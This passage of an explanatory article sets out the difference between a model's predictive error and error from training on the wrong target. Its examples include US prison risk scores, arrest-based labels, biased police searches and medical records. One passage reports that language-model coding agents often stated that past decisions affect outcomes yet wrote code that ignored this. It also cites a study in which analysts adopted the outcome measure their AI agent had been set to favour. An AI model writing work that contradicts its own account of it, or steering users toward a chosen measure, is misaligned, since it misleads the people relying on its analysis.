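# Capability errors and target-specification errors in AI systems trained on institutional records

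## Two ways an AI system can be wrong: poor prediction and the wrong target

Prisons, tax offices, hospitals and police forces use statistical models to help decide whom to release, audit, treat or watch. Builders train such a model on past cases, giving it facts about each person, such as age or earlier arrests, and a result that an institution recorded afterwards. The model learns to predict the result from the facts. It may predict the recorded result poorly, or it may predict it well even though that result differs from what the decision-maker needed to know.

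PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), a risk score that US federal prisons use, is an example of a system with the wrong target. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Federal Bureau of Prisons to assess the risk of everyone in its custody. To do this, PATTERN adds up points for up to 15 items, including age, criminal history and courses finished in prison. The score affects how long people stay in prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those who remain in the lower risk levels earn five more days.

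PATTERN forecasts fairly well. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people who left federal custody in fiscal year 2019 and reported AUCs of .745 to .776. The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who "recidivated" had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not; guessing gives .5. Although the tool ranks roughly a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order, Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) also judged it "highly predictive" in *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment*.

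PATTERN predicts general recidivism, which the government's review defines as a rearrest, or a return to federal custody, within three years of release. Yet an undated article from the National Institute of Justice describes PATTERN as a measure of "individuals' risk of engaging in crime", which treats a forecast of arrests as a forecast of crimes. The government's review acknowledges concern that the outcome "captures arrest rather than conviction", and in September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced work with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on reconviction.

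### The two errors

Y is the true outcome that the decision-maker wants to know or bring about. In this case, it is whether a released person commits a crime. Y′ is the label that an institution recorded and the model learns to predict, here a rearrest or a return to custody. X stands for the facts on file about a person, and f(X) is the model's prediction.

Even a perfect model cannot foresee each person's future from a handful of facts. The best it can do is to give the average result among all people who share the same facts. For the recorded label that average is E[Y′ | X], and for the true outcome it is E[Y | X]. The two errors follow:

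- *Capability error* is the gap between f(X) and E[Y′ | X], that is, between the model's prediction and the best possible prediction of the record.
- *Target-specification error* is the gap between E[Y′ | X] and E[Y | X], that is, between the best possible prediction of the record and the best possible prediction of the truth.

More data or a better algorithm can shrink capability error. Neither helps with target-specification error, because f does not appear in it. (The two gaps add up to the model's whole distance from the best forecast of the truth, and they can pull in opposite directions.)

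Y depends on what the prediction is for. A county that wants to know how many jail cells it will need wants to forecast arrests, so for that use Y and Y′ are the same. The same model has a target-specification error when a judge or a prison treats its output as a forecast of crime, even though its weights and its accuracy at predicting arrests are unchanged.

### From conduct to training label

A crime can become a training label only if somebody notices it. Crimes that are neither reported nor seen by police never reach administrative records, and what police see depends on where they are. Two people who sell drugs equally often in different parts of a city can therefore have different arrest records. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites research from Seattle in which the concentration of police in certain areas led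 to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did so. It also cites a study that used mobile phone movement to estimate how much people speed. Police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after the researchers adjusted for those estimates.

An official decision comes next. An officer who sees an offence may make an arrest, give a warning or do nothing, and may also arrest the wrong person. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that a tool that treats arrests as crimes misses both false arrests and offences that lead to no arrest. A forecast of arrest may therefore be too high or too low as a forecast of crime, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also notes. The size of the error can also change over time. The PATTERN review warns that the pandemic and the civil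 unrest of 2020 may have changed policing and arrest patterns, which could alter the recidivism figures for later cohorts even if nobody's conduct changed.

Data entry also introduces ordinary mistakes. In January 2021, reviewers reported discrepancies in how PATTERN's developers had scored and coded its risk items, and the government rebuilt the tool from corrected data. Those errors were in the inputs, but a clerk can just as easily mistype an outcome. Over thousands of cases, such errors tend to average out if they are random, but not if they correlate with neighbourhood or race.

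In the last step, the model's builders decide which entries count and for how long. PATTERN's general measure excludes arrests for traffic offences other than drunk driving and covers up to three years. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, counts any new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. These choices can greatly change the recidivism rate measured for the same people. Among the people released in fiscal year 2019, 27.0 per cent were recidivists after one year and 44.8 per cent after three, but the three-year figure is 17.2 per cent if only arrests for violence count.

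Three problems can arise along this path. *Label bias* is a systematic difference between Y′ and Y, as when a person in a heavily policed district is arrested more often than someone elsewhere who offends equally often. *Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only for the cases someone chose to check. A tax office, for example, learns whether a return was honest only by auditing it. A *feedback loop* arises when a system's output determines which data are collected next. Social Science Space's *Beware! Big Data Is Not Free of Discrimination* (2015) describes a Chicago police algorithm that used past arrests to direct officers where to look, so the arrests they then made could affect where it directed them next.

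Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, tax audits can be free of label bias and still provide no information about the returns that nobody audited.

### Why the usual test misses the wrong target

Engineers normally check a model on a held-out test set, a part of the records put aside before training. They compare the model's predictions for those cases with the labels on file. This is a good way to find capability error. A model that has merely memorised its training cases will do badly on new ones.

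But the new cases are also labelled with Y′, because they came through the same patrols, decisions and database. The test therefore compares f(X) with the record, not with Y. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, write that when the training and test data carry the same mislabelling, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes." The test can even mislead builders about which changes help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a person's neighbourhood to a model can improve its forecast of arrests while making it a worse guide to behaviour, and a test set would show only the improvement.

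Fairness tests have the same problem. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) explains that two people with the same chance of reoffending may have different chances of rearrest, so a tool can look fair when researchers check it against rearrest but be unfair by the same metric against reoffending. PATTERN's general scores overpredict rearrest for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. If police also arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the scores overstate Black people's risk of *offending*, relative to white people's, by more than the review could measure.

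Checking one tool against another does not help much either. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other arrest-based tools' scores, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that it is also unclear what score a model should reach against a stand-in for the truth. To learn anything about Y, researchers need evidence from outside the process that produced the labels.

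### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of this language began in law. Barocas and Selbst (2014) argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that an algorithm can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers through its data. In testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) described the process step by step, starting with "defining the problem". An employer who wants the "best" candidates must turn that word into something measurable, and different definitions will favour different people. They also divided harmful models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good", meaning that they accurately pick up existing inequality. This distinction does not quite match the one between capability error and target-specification error, but it does already separate harm from inaccuracy.

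Passi and Barocas watched a team define a problem during six months of fieldwork at a large US e-commerce company. The team worked on a project at a subsidiary that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its goal was to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team took quality to mean that a particular dealer would finance the person. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, and because the scores came in overlapping ranges, it settled on predicting whether a score exceeded 500. Even that proved too hard, and the company halted the project. By then the original question had been lost, and a business analyst was explaining the failure as a difficulty in telling one low credit score from another.

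This sort of drift seems to be ordinary practice. Guerdan (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they weigh a target's validity against, among other things, how easy it is to predict, and sometimes replace a target that is hard to predict. Such a swap lowers capability error by design, but its effect on target-specification error is unknown unless somebody checks.

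Jacobs and Wallach supplied a more general theory, borrowed from the social sciences. They call the thing researchers want to measure, such as a person's risk of reoffending, a *construct*. Researchers cannot observe a construct directly, so they *operationalise* it by tying it to something they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the construct and its measurement, which computer scientists overlook because they treat the two as the same thing. Later papers use the same idea under other names. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), for example, calls it "proxy-construct mismatch".

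### Outcomes that never happened

The closest earlier term to "target-specification error" is "target specification bias", from Tal (2023), *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*. Tal's main example dates from 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was helping to build models to advise doctors on which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. A more readable model trained on the same data then learned a strange rule, that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

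In the records, asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew these patients were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. The death counts were correct, but a hospital that followed the forecast would have given asthmatics low priority for the intensive care that had been saving them.

On Tal's account, the doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care, but the records showed deaths under the care each patient actually got. Decision-makers typically want to predict a *counterfactual* outcome, one that would occur under conditions that do not hold. Tal distinguishes the resulting target specification bias from two lesser faults: mistakes in recording an event, and differences between the labels people meant to collect and the labels they got.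 The bias remains even after both are corrected. (Target-specification error, as defined above, is broader and includes all three wherever they shift the best possible forecast.) More data from the same hospital would not expose the bias, because the hospital would go on treating asthmatics differently.

Tal argues that labels are only an accessible stand-in for the target. This is his answer to the possible objection that machine learning only promised to fit the world as it is. He points to how physicists treat clocks. The official definition of the second assumes a caesium atom free of all disturbance, which no laboratory can produce, so metrologists estimate how far each real clock departs from the ideal and include that in its stated accuracy. Tal would like the makers of medical models to do the same.

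Physicists agree on their ideal atom, but in medicine somebody has to choose the counterfactual, and Tal concedes that patients, doctors and insurers may choose differently. Prisons face the same choice. A person's risk of offending after release with close supervision is a different quantity from the risk without supervision, and a prison cannot tell from a file of past arrests which one it should estimate.

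Tal takes the pneumonia story from Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, distinguish a system that cannot do a task from one that competently pursues the wrong objective. A model with no capability error and a large target-specification error is a simple example of the second kind.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found something similar in AI systems that build predictive models. They asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. In each setting, the useful target was what would happen to a person without intervention, but the data also included people who had received one. Under suitable assumptions, a simple remedy is to train only on the people who received no intervention. With no hint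 in the prompt, the six earlier models never produced a suitable procedure for child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models produced one in 23 per cent of child-welfare responses and 2 per cent of healthcare responses, but in 78 per cent of employment responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, success rose to 99–100 per cent.

The models could write the right code, but mostly did not unless told what to target. In 57 per cent of their unprompted child-welfare responses, the newer models wrote that past decisions affect outcomes but produced code that did not account for this. A careful reader could catch the mismatch, but many may miss it. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

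Accuracy still matters. Where arrests follow crime closely, a better forecast of arrests should also be a better forecast of crime, and fewer people will suffer from wrong decisions. Where arrests don't follow crime closely, a better fit to the record might make no meaningful difference, or might reproduce the record's distortion more faithfully. The empirical question is when improving a system's accuracy reduces harm, leaves it unchanged, or makes it worse.

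## When a better fit to the record is a worse fit to the truth

When labels are biased, a model that predicts them better can fit the truth less well, although engineers usually treat it as the better model. A little algebra gives the exact condition under which this happens.

### Adding up the two errors

Write m for E[Y | x] and m′ for E[Y′ | x], the best possible forecasts of the truth and of the record. The capability error and the target-specification error then add up to the distance between a model's prediction f and m:

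f − m = (f − m′) + (m′ − m)

Squaring this and averaging over everyone gives

E[(f − m)²] = E[(f − m′)²] + E[(m′ − m)²] + 2E[(f − m′)(m′ − m)]

The left side is the model's total error against the truth. On the right, E[(f − m′)²] is the average squared capability error, and E[(m′ − m)²] is the average squared target-specification error.

The last item, the cross term, depends on whether the two errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose police miss most offences in a district, so the record is too low there. The cross term is positive if the model predicts fewer arrests than the record contains, because its error adds to the record's, and negative if it predicts more, because its error then partly offsets the record's.

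A perfect predictor of the record has no capability error and no cross term, so its total error equals the target-specification error. An imperfect model has a lower total error whenever the cross term is negative and larger in size than the capability error. Training such a model to fit the record perfectly increases its total error, because it removes errors that were cancelling part of the target-specification error.

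In each of two hypothetical districts of equal size, 10 per cent of people commit an offence, but police record arrests for 6 per cent of people in district A and 2 per cent in district B. The only other fact on file is each person's district.

| | District A | District B | Mean squared error against the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True offence rate | 10% | 10% | – |
| Perfect predictor of arrests | 6% | 2% | 0.0040 |
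| Cruder predictor | 4% | 4% | 0.0036 |

The cruder predictor misses each arrest rate by two percentage points, so its capability error is 0.0004, but its cross term of −0.0008 more than offsets that. It also gives both districts the same risk, as it should, while the perfect predictor of arrests rates people in district A as three times as risky as people in district B.

Both predictors' estimates are far too low because police miss most offences in both districts. This general undercount accounts for 0.0036 of each predictor's error. The perfect predictor of arrests has a further 0.0004 of error because it also reproduces the false difference between the districts.

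Anyone choosing between the models with a held-out test would pick the wrong one. On individual arrest records, the perfect predictor has a mean squared error of 0.0380 and the cruder one 0.0384. The gap is again 0.0004, but in the other direction. Both errors are larger than before because they include the part of each person's future that nobody can predict from a district.

If the arrest records stay the same but the true offence rates are instead 12 per cent in district A and 8 per cent in district B, the perfect predictor of arrests has an error of 0.0036 against the truth and the cruder model has an error of 0.0040. The model that fits the record better then also fits the truth better. The arrest rates are identical in the two cases, so nobody could tell from them which model to prefer.

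### When an extra feature makes things worse

In practice, builders usually choose which facts to include in a model, rather than choosing between a perfect model and a crude one. The common advice is to include everything, since a model can ignore whatever doesn't help. In the 2024 published version of their paper, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when this "kitchen sink" approach fails.

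They compare two models, each of which predicts the record as well as its inputs allow. The simple model uses the features X and predicts E[Y′ | X]. The complex model adds the features Z and predicts E[Y′ | X, Z]. Their Theorem 1 is an exact identity:

(complex model's squared error against Y) − (simple model's squared error against Y) = (E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]) − 2E[Cov(complex prediction, Y | X)]

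The difference between the two variances is the variation in the record that Z explains beyond X. It is never negative, and it equals the improvement an engineer would see in a test against the record. The covariance is positive if, among people with the same X, those with higher scores from the complex model also tend to have higher true outcomes.

If the covariance is zero or negative, therefore, adding Z cannot bring the predictions closer to the truth, and it makes them worse if it changes them at all. Even when the covariance is positive, the complex model predicts the truth better only if the covariance is more than *half* the variation in the record that Z explains. In the two-district example, the arrest rates are four points apart, so knowing someone's district would improve the forecast only if the true offence rates differed in the same direction by more than two points.

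Computing that covariance requires the truth, so the paper also gives a rule that is easier to reason about. Corollary 1 covers a single extra feature Z that enters the complex model linearly, as a constant times Z. Leaving Z out gives a better forecast of the truth if, given X, its average covariances with the record and with the truth have opposite signs, or if its average covariance with the truth is zero. The original two-district example, with equal offence rates, is the zero-covariance case.

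### Why a neighbourhood can point the wrong way

In a model that includes both neighbourhood and past arrests, neighbourhood can easily predict more arrests but less crime.

Suppose two people have three past arrests each. The first lives where police catch 60 per cent of offences and the second where they catch 20 per cent, as in districts A and B. Taken at face value, three arrests suggest about five offences by the first person and about fifteen by the second. If past offending predicts future offending, the second person is more likely to offend again. But past conduct is only a partial guide, so the gap in their offending will probably narrow, while the gap in policing stays the same. The first person can therefore be less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again.

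Past arrests are a *collider*, the statistical term for a variable with two causes, here offending and policing. Even if the two causes are unrelated in the whole population, people with the same number of arrests will tend to have offended less where policing is heavier, because fewer offences produce the same record there.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built a simulated model of this process. Z is the level of policing where a person lives, B₀ and B₁ are the person's offending in an earlier and a later period, and A₀ and A₁ are the person's arrests in those periods:

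B₀ = βZ + noise  
B₁ = βZ + noise  
A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise  
A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise

The number α is the direct effect of policing on arrests, γ is the effect of offending on arrests, and β links neighbourhood to offending. The covariance between the noise in B₀ and B₁ is δ, so some people offend persistently for reasons unrelated to where they live. Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and tried a range of values for β. Their simple model predicts later arrests from earlier arrests, and their complex model also uses neighbourhood.

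When β is zero, neighbourhood has no effect on offending. Given past arrests, its covariance with later offending is then −αγδ, or −0.064, and its covariance with later *arrests* is about +0.31. The signs are opposite, as the corollary requires.

With β at zero, the equations give the complex model a root mean squared error of 0.91 on arrests, compared with 0.97 for the simple model. On offending, the complex model's error is 1.07 and the simple model's is 0.99. Guessing the average for everyone would give 1.00, so the model that forecasts arrests better is less accurate on offending than that guess.

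The simple model stays ahead until β reaches about 0.38. At that point, the link between neighbourhood and offending is almost as strong as the direct effect of policing on arrests. So the result holds even when neighbourhood is moderately linked to offending.

### The felony arrest cases

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then turned to real data, using 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county from 2013 to 2019. They included only people listed as Black or non-Hispanic white. Their simple model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The complex model added whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

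The rearrests were real, but the data did not show who had actually offended again. The researchers therefore *simulated* the true offences, giving each person the following chance of a new one:

Pr(B₁ = 1) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + A₀/2 + ρZ)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. A₀ is now a count of past arrests, and Z is 1 for an arrest in a high-policing area and 0 otherwise. The number ρ sets how much more or less likely people from those areas are to offend than others of the same age and arrest history. For example, a 30-year-old with two past arrests from an ordinary area has a 43 per cent chance of offending. In a high-policing area, that chance is 21 per cent if ρ is −1 and 67 per cent if ρ is +1.

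The researchers tried values of ρ from −2 to 2 and used AUC to measure how well each model ranked people. The simple model ranked future offenders better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did so when ρ was sufficiently positive.

The study therefore shows what follows from each assumed value of ρ, but not which value is right for this county. The collider argument gives a reason to expect a negative value if neighbourhood has little effect on conduct, but a strong enough effect would make ρ positive. The researchers also chose the simulated truth's weights on age and past arrests to resemble those from a regression on real rearrests, which assumes that the record is roughly right about both. If police also watch young people or people with long records more closely, the simulation would not capture the effect.

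### Cases where the truth is available

In some other settings, researchers can check the prediction against a measured outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did so with health-care spending data and found that their simple model identified more of the sickest patients. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) does so for diabetes, using a US health survey that asks people whether they have been diagnosed and also measures their blood sugar, which reveals undiagnosed cases.

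Doctors miss more diabetes in people without health insurance. Mikhaeil and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 per cent of uninsured Americans with diabetes have no diagnosis, compared with 16 per cent of those with insurance. When they trained a model on diagnoses, adding insurance status made its predictions of actual diabetes worse, even though insurance status is informative. Both versions underestimated the risk, and a model that includes insurance status can push uninsured people further down the list for testing.

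Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, ran a more controlled test on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as the truth and made a biased copy by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points. They trained models on the biased copy.

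One model used 396 measures that admissions officers consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendation letters. Another used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text. A third, "kitchen sink" model used both. The models with embeddings fitted the biased scores better, but the model with only the officers' measures was closest to the original scores.

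The embeddings predicted applicants' gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.617 for the officers' measures. Gender helped predict the biased scores, but it had no significant link to the original scores after the researchers adjusted for the officers' measures. When the bias was greatest, the top 20 per cent of applicants ranked by the embeddings alone, if admitted, would have included almost no women.

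Restricting the features didn't always work. In another run, Isley and colleagues biased the scores in favour of people who had studied economics, business or engineering. An applicant's subject is a legitimate measure and was already on the officers' list, so the restricted model learned to give it too much weight. As the bias grew, the original scores of the people the restricted model selected fell, and eventually they were lower than those of the people selected using embeddings. Dropping a feature only helps if the bias enters mainly through that feature.

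### When more information still helps

Many inaccurate records don't cause this problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the record equals the truth plus random noise, and the noise is independent of every feature in the model, then adding features helps, or at least does no harm. This is because such noise shifts every forecast by the same amount, so a feature that improves the forecast of the record improves the forecast of the truth equally.

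Arrests don't quite fit this description, because police can miss an offence only if there was one. But the theorem gives a similar answer if police catch the same fraction p of offences everywhere. The complex model's squared error minus the simple model's is then −p(2 − p) times the variation in true offence rates that Z explains beyond X, which is never positive. If police catch only one offence in a hundred, the forecasts will be much too low, but extra features will still bring them closer to the truth. This also holds if police arrest a fixed share of innocent people, as long as offenders are still more likely to be arrested.

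*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats additive noise as a mild problem and error rates that depend on the true outcome as a more serious one. Such error rates do bias the forecast, as the paper notes, but they make a feature misleading only if they also vary with one of the model's inputs, as when police catch more offences in one district than in another.

The size of that variation matters too. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found, across several datasets, that label bias harmed fairness more where the features strongly revealed people's group. In data from COMPAS, where the features revealed group only weakly, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference to the paper's fairness measure. The study measured gaps between groups, not overall error, but it suggests that some models can learn little of the bias in their labels.

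### The correlation nobody can measure

To apply the corollary, a builder needs to know how a feature relates to both the record and the truth. The data reveal only the first relationship, since a builder who had the truth would predict it directly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample if possible, and otherwise simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions, as they did with the felony cases. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) likewise recommends sensitivity analysis when a proxy label is unavoidable.

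Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that modeling how the truth turns into the record, and using that model to work backwards, is better than either including or dropping a feature. For diabetes, they assumed that uninsured people need more severe symptoms to get a diagnosis, and used the published estimates of missed cases to decide how much more severe. The resulting predictions closely matched those of a model trained on actual diabetes status.

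They tried the same approach in the simulated world of arrests and offending, where it beat both the simple and the complex model at every value of β and came close to a model trained on the true offences. The approach's errors were also unrelated to neighbourhood, unlike those of the simple and complex models. Simply leaving neighbourhood out can therefore lower the total error but still produce predictions that are too high in some places and too low in others.

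But the researchers had given their model starting assumptions centred on the correct values of β and γ. When they gave it wrong values, its accuracy fell, and a wrong β brought back the errors that vary with neighbourhood. Diabetes researchers can estimate missed diagnoses with blood tests, but there is no such test for crime, and Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude that forecasts of crime from arrests will always depend on prior assumptions about crime. Their method at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that others can vary them, while choosing between the simple and the complex model leaves them implicit.

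### More error is not always more harm

All of these results concern distance from the truth. Whether a prediction hurts anyone also depends on what people do with it.

Suppose a county offers a useful support programme to everyone with a predicted risk above 5 per cent. In the original two-district example, everyone's true risk is 10 per cent, so everyone should get a place. If the county uses the perfect predictor of arrests, everyone in district A gets a place and nobody in district B does. The cruder predictor is closer to the truth, but it predicts a 4 per cent risk for everyone, so nobody gets a place. Using it treats the districts equally but leads to twice as many wrong decisions.

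With a cut-off of 3 per cent, the cruder predictor gets every decision right, while the perfect predictor of arrests still leaves out district B. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, the two lead to the same decisions despite their different errors. If a high score leads to detention rather than support, the false difference harms district A.

An average can also hide harm to particular groups. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) describes a medical model that is calibrated overall, meaning that among patients with the same predicted risk, the share who have the outcome matches the prediction. For the whole population, using the model is better than treating everyone or treating no one. Yet it is worse than treating no one for men, and worse than treating everyone for women. The paper also describes a poorly calibrated model that does at least as well as both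 policies.

Harm can occur even if the record is correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the best prospects, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most. Those patients then die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model's AUC rises.

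In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, whether using a model causes harm depends on how treatment changes and how each group responds to that change, not on the model's accuracy on past data. AUC can rise after deployment whether patients are helped or harmed. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good prospects, a higher AUC means that the patients who no longer get treatment are doing worse. If it used to treat no one, a higher AUC means that the patients it now treats are doing better.

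## When biased records produce a biased model, and when they do not

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) examines the common expectation that a model trained on the work of prejudiced officials will be prejudiced too. Using a mathematical model of police searches, it finds that this holds for some training labels and fails for others. With one common label, the more the police discriminate against a group, the more lenient the trained model becomes toward that group.

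### A model of police searches

An officer has stopped someone and must decide whether to search them for contraband. In the model, each person has four attributes:

- X, the features that go on file, such as age, gender, and the time and place of the stop
- U, the features that only the officer sees, such as how the person behaves
- R, which is 1 for Black people and 0 for white people
- Y, which is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 otherwise

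The officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost c for every search. A biased officer also gains an extra τ from searching a Black person. The officer therefore carries out a search (S = 1) whenever

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

In other words, the officer judges everyone's risk correctly but needs less suspicion to search a Black person. Economists call this taste-based discrimination.

A data scientist later receives the files. They contain X, R and S for everyone, but Y only for the people the police searched. That leaves three possible training labels:

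- *Contraband if searched*: drop the unsearched people and predict Y for the rest.
- *Search*: predict the officer's decision, S, for everyone.
- *Searched and found*: predict Y × S for everyone, which counts each unsearched person as innocent.

### A small example of reversal

In this example, 100 Black people and 100 white people have the same recorded features, and 16 people in each group carry contraband. Officers can also see how suspicious each person looks, which the file doesn't show. In each group, 20 people look very suspicious, and 8 of them carry contraband; 30 look slightly suspicious, and 6 of them do; and 50 look ordinary, and 2 of them do. The cost c is 0.3, so officers search white people only if they look very suspicious. The table gives the rate that a perfect predictor of each label would learn.

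| | People searched | Contraband if searched | Search | Searched and found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people, any τ | 20 | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Black people, τ = 0 | 20 | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Black people, τ = 0.15 | 50 | 28% | 50% | 14% |
| Black people, τ = 0.30 | 100 | 16% | 100% | 16% |

As the bias grows, the model trained on the label "contraband if searched" gives Black people lower scores. At τ = 0.15, a department that searched everyone with a score of at least 30 per cent would search all of these white people and none of the Black people. Models trained on the other two labels make Black people look riskier as the bias grows, which is bias inheritance.

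Reversal doesn't make the model fair or correct. The true rate is 16 per cent in both groups, and at τ = 0.15 the contraband-if-searched model overstates it for both, though less for Black people. At τ = 0.30 the police search every Black person, so the files contain that group's true rate, and two of the labels recover it exactly. But Black people still look much safer than white people under one of these labels (16 against 40 per cent) and twice as risky under the other (16 against 8 per cent), because the files on white people still don't give the true rate.

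### Why this holds in general

Write μ for E[Y | X, R], the true contraband rate among people with the same file, and U\* for the amount by which the officer's private information moves the estimate for one person above or below μ. The officer searches when U\* ≥ c − τR − μ, so the rate among searched people is

μ + E[U\* | U\* ≥ c − τR − μ]

When τ rises, the threshold for Black people falls. Lowering a threshold cannot raise the average of the values above it, because the people it adds all have lower values than those already included. So the predicted rate for Black people falls or stays the same. For white people R is 0, so τ does not affect their threshold or predicted rate.

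The two inheritance results are simpler. A lower threshold adds searches and removes none, so the share of Black people who are searched cannot fall. The extra searches can only add finds, so the share of Black people who are searched and found with something cannot fall either.

None of these predictors has any capability error, so they differ only because their targets differ. For contraband if searched, the target-specification error is the second term in the formula, which is never negative. Searched and found underestimates the true rate by the contraband carried by people nobody searched. In this model, the true rate therefore always lies between the two predictions, and more searching brings both closer to it.

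In hiring, discrimination produces fewer labels for the group it harms, but Rambachan and Roth show that reversal still occurs. A prejudiced manager hires Black applicants only when they seem exceptionally promising in ways the file doesn't capture. Those hired then perform well, so a model trained on the performance of past hires rates Black applicants more highly. Unlike biased police searches, which make forecasts for Black people more accurate, biased hiring makes them less accurate.

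### The New York simulation

Rambachan and Roth illustrated these results with records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, which cover more than 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They used only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people that led to a search, since only those had a known result, and split these stops into two parts.

On one part, they fitted a model to predict contraband from the recorded features, race and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". The stated reason stood in for U, so they later hid it from the algorithm. On the other part, they "undid" the searches of people whose predicted risk fell below a threshold, which differed by race. They always kept half of the searches but varied the share of those that involved Black people from 80 to 95 per cent. They then trained a model on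 each of the three labels and measured what fraction of Black people it placed in the riskier half.

As the bias grew, that fraction fell for the label "contraband if searched" and rose for the other two labels, as the theorems predict. The predictions therefore held with real features, a finite sample and ordinary logistic regression. But the researchers added the bias by shifting a threshold, so the experiment cannot show whether New York's officers discriminated in that way. *Ground(less) Truth* warns that synthetic tests of this kind can make people overconfident when real data are generated differently.

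### Do the assumptions hold?

Reversal requires bias to affect only the choice of whom to search. The model starts with people the police have already stopped, so it leaves out any bias in the stops. Rambachan and Roth also assume that officers record the results honestly, neither fabricating evidence against Black people nor ignoring evidence against white people. Fairly little dishonesty would cancel the effect. In the example with τ = 0.15, police search 50 Black people and find contraband on 14. If officers falsely reported contraband on 6 of the other 36, the learned rate would return to 40 per cent, the same as for white people.

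Officers must also have useful private information, and evidence from Texas casts doubt on whether they do. Feigenberg and Miller, in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied traffic stops by highway patrol troopers. Troopers searched Black and Hispanic drivers at more than twice the rate of white drivers, but those searches were no more likely to find contraband. Troopers who searched a larger share of the drivers they stopped also found contraband in about the same share of searches as other troopers.

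If troopers searched the most suspicious people first, those who searched more people should have found contraband in a smaller share of their searches, just as the rate in the example falls from 40 to 28 to 16 per cent. The flat pattern suggests that troopers had little useful information about whom to search, although it could also arise if those who searched most were the best at choosing. If the police had no useful private information, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband would learn the same rate however biased they were (16 per cent in the example), so it would neither inherit nor reverse their bias.

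Rambachan and Roth prove that reversal still occurs when officers' judgements contain random errors, provided the errors meet a technical condition. They acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, may lead to different conclusions.

The baseline model also uses race as a feature, which the law may forbid. The results still hold if other features reveal race perfectly. If they don't, the gap between the groups can grow or shrink. For example, growing bias might lead police to search more Black people whose recorded features are common among white people. Police would find little in those extra searches, which would mainly lower the predictions for *white* people. It is hard to tell by reading a file how much it reveals about a person's race or gender. When Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender from their master's applications,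 a model could still predict applicants' gender with an AUC of 0.81.

### Which records fit which label

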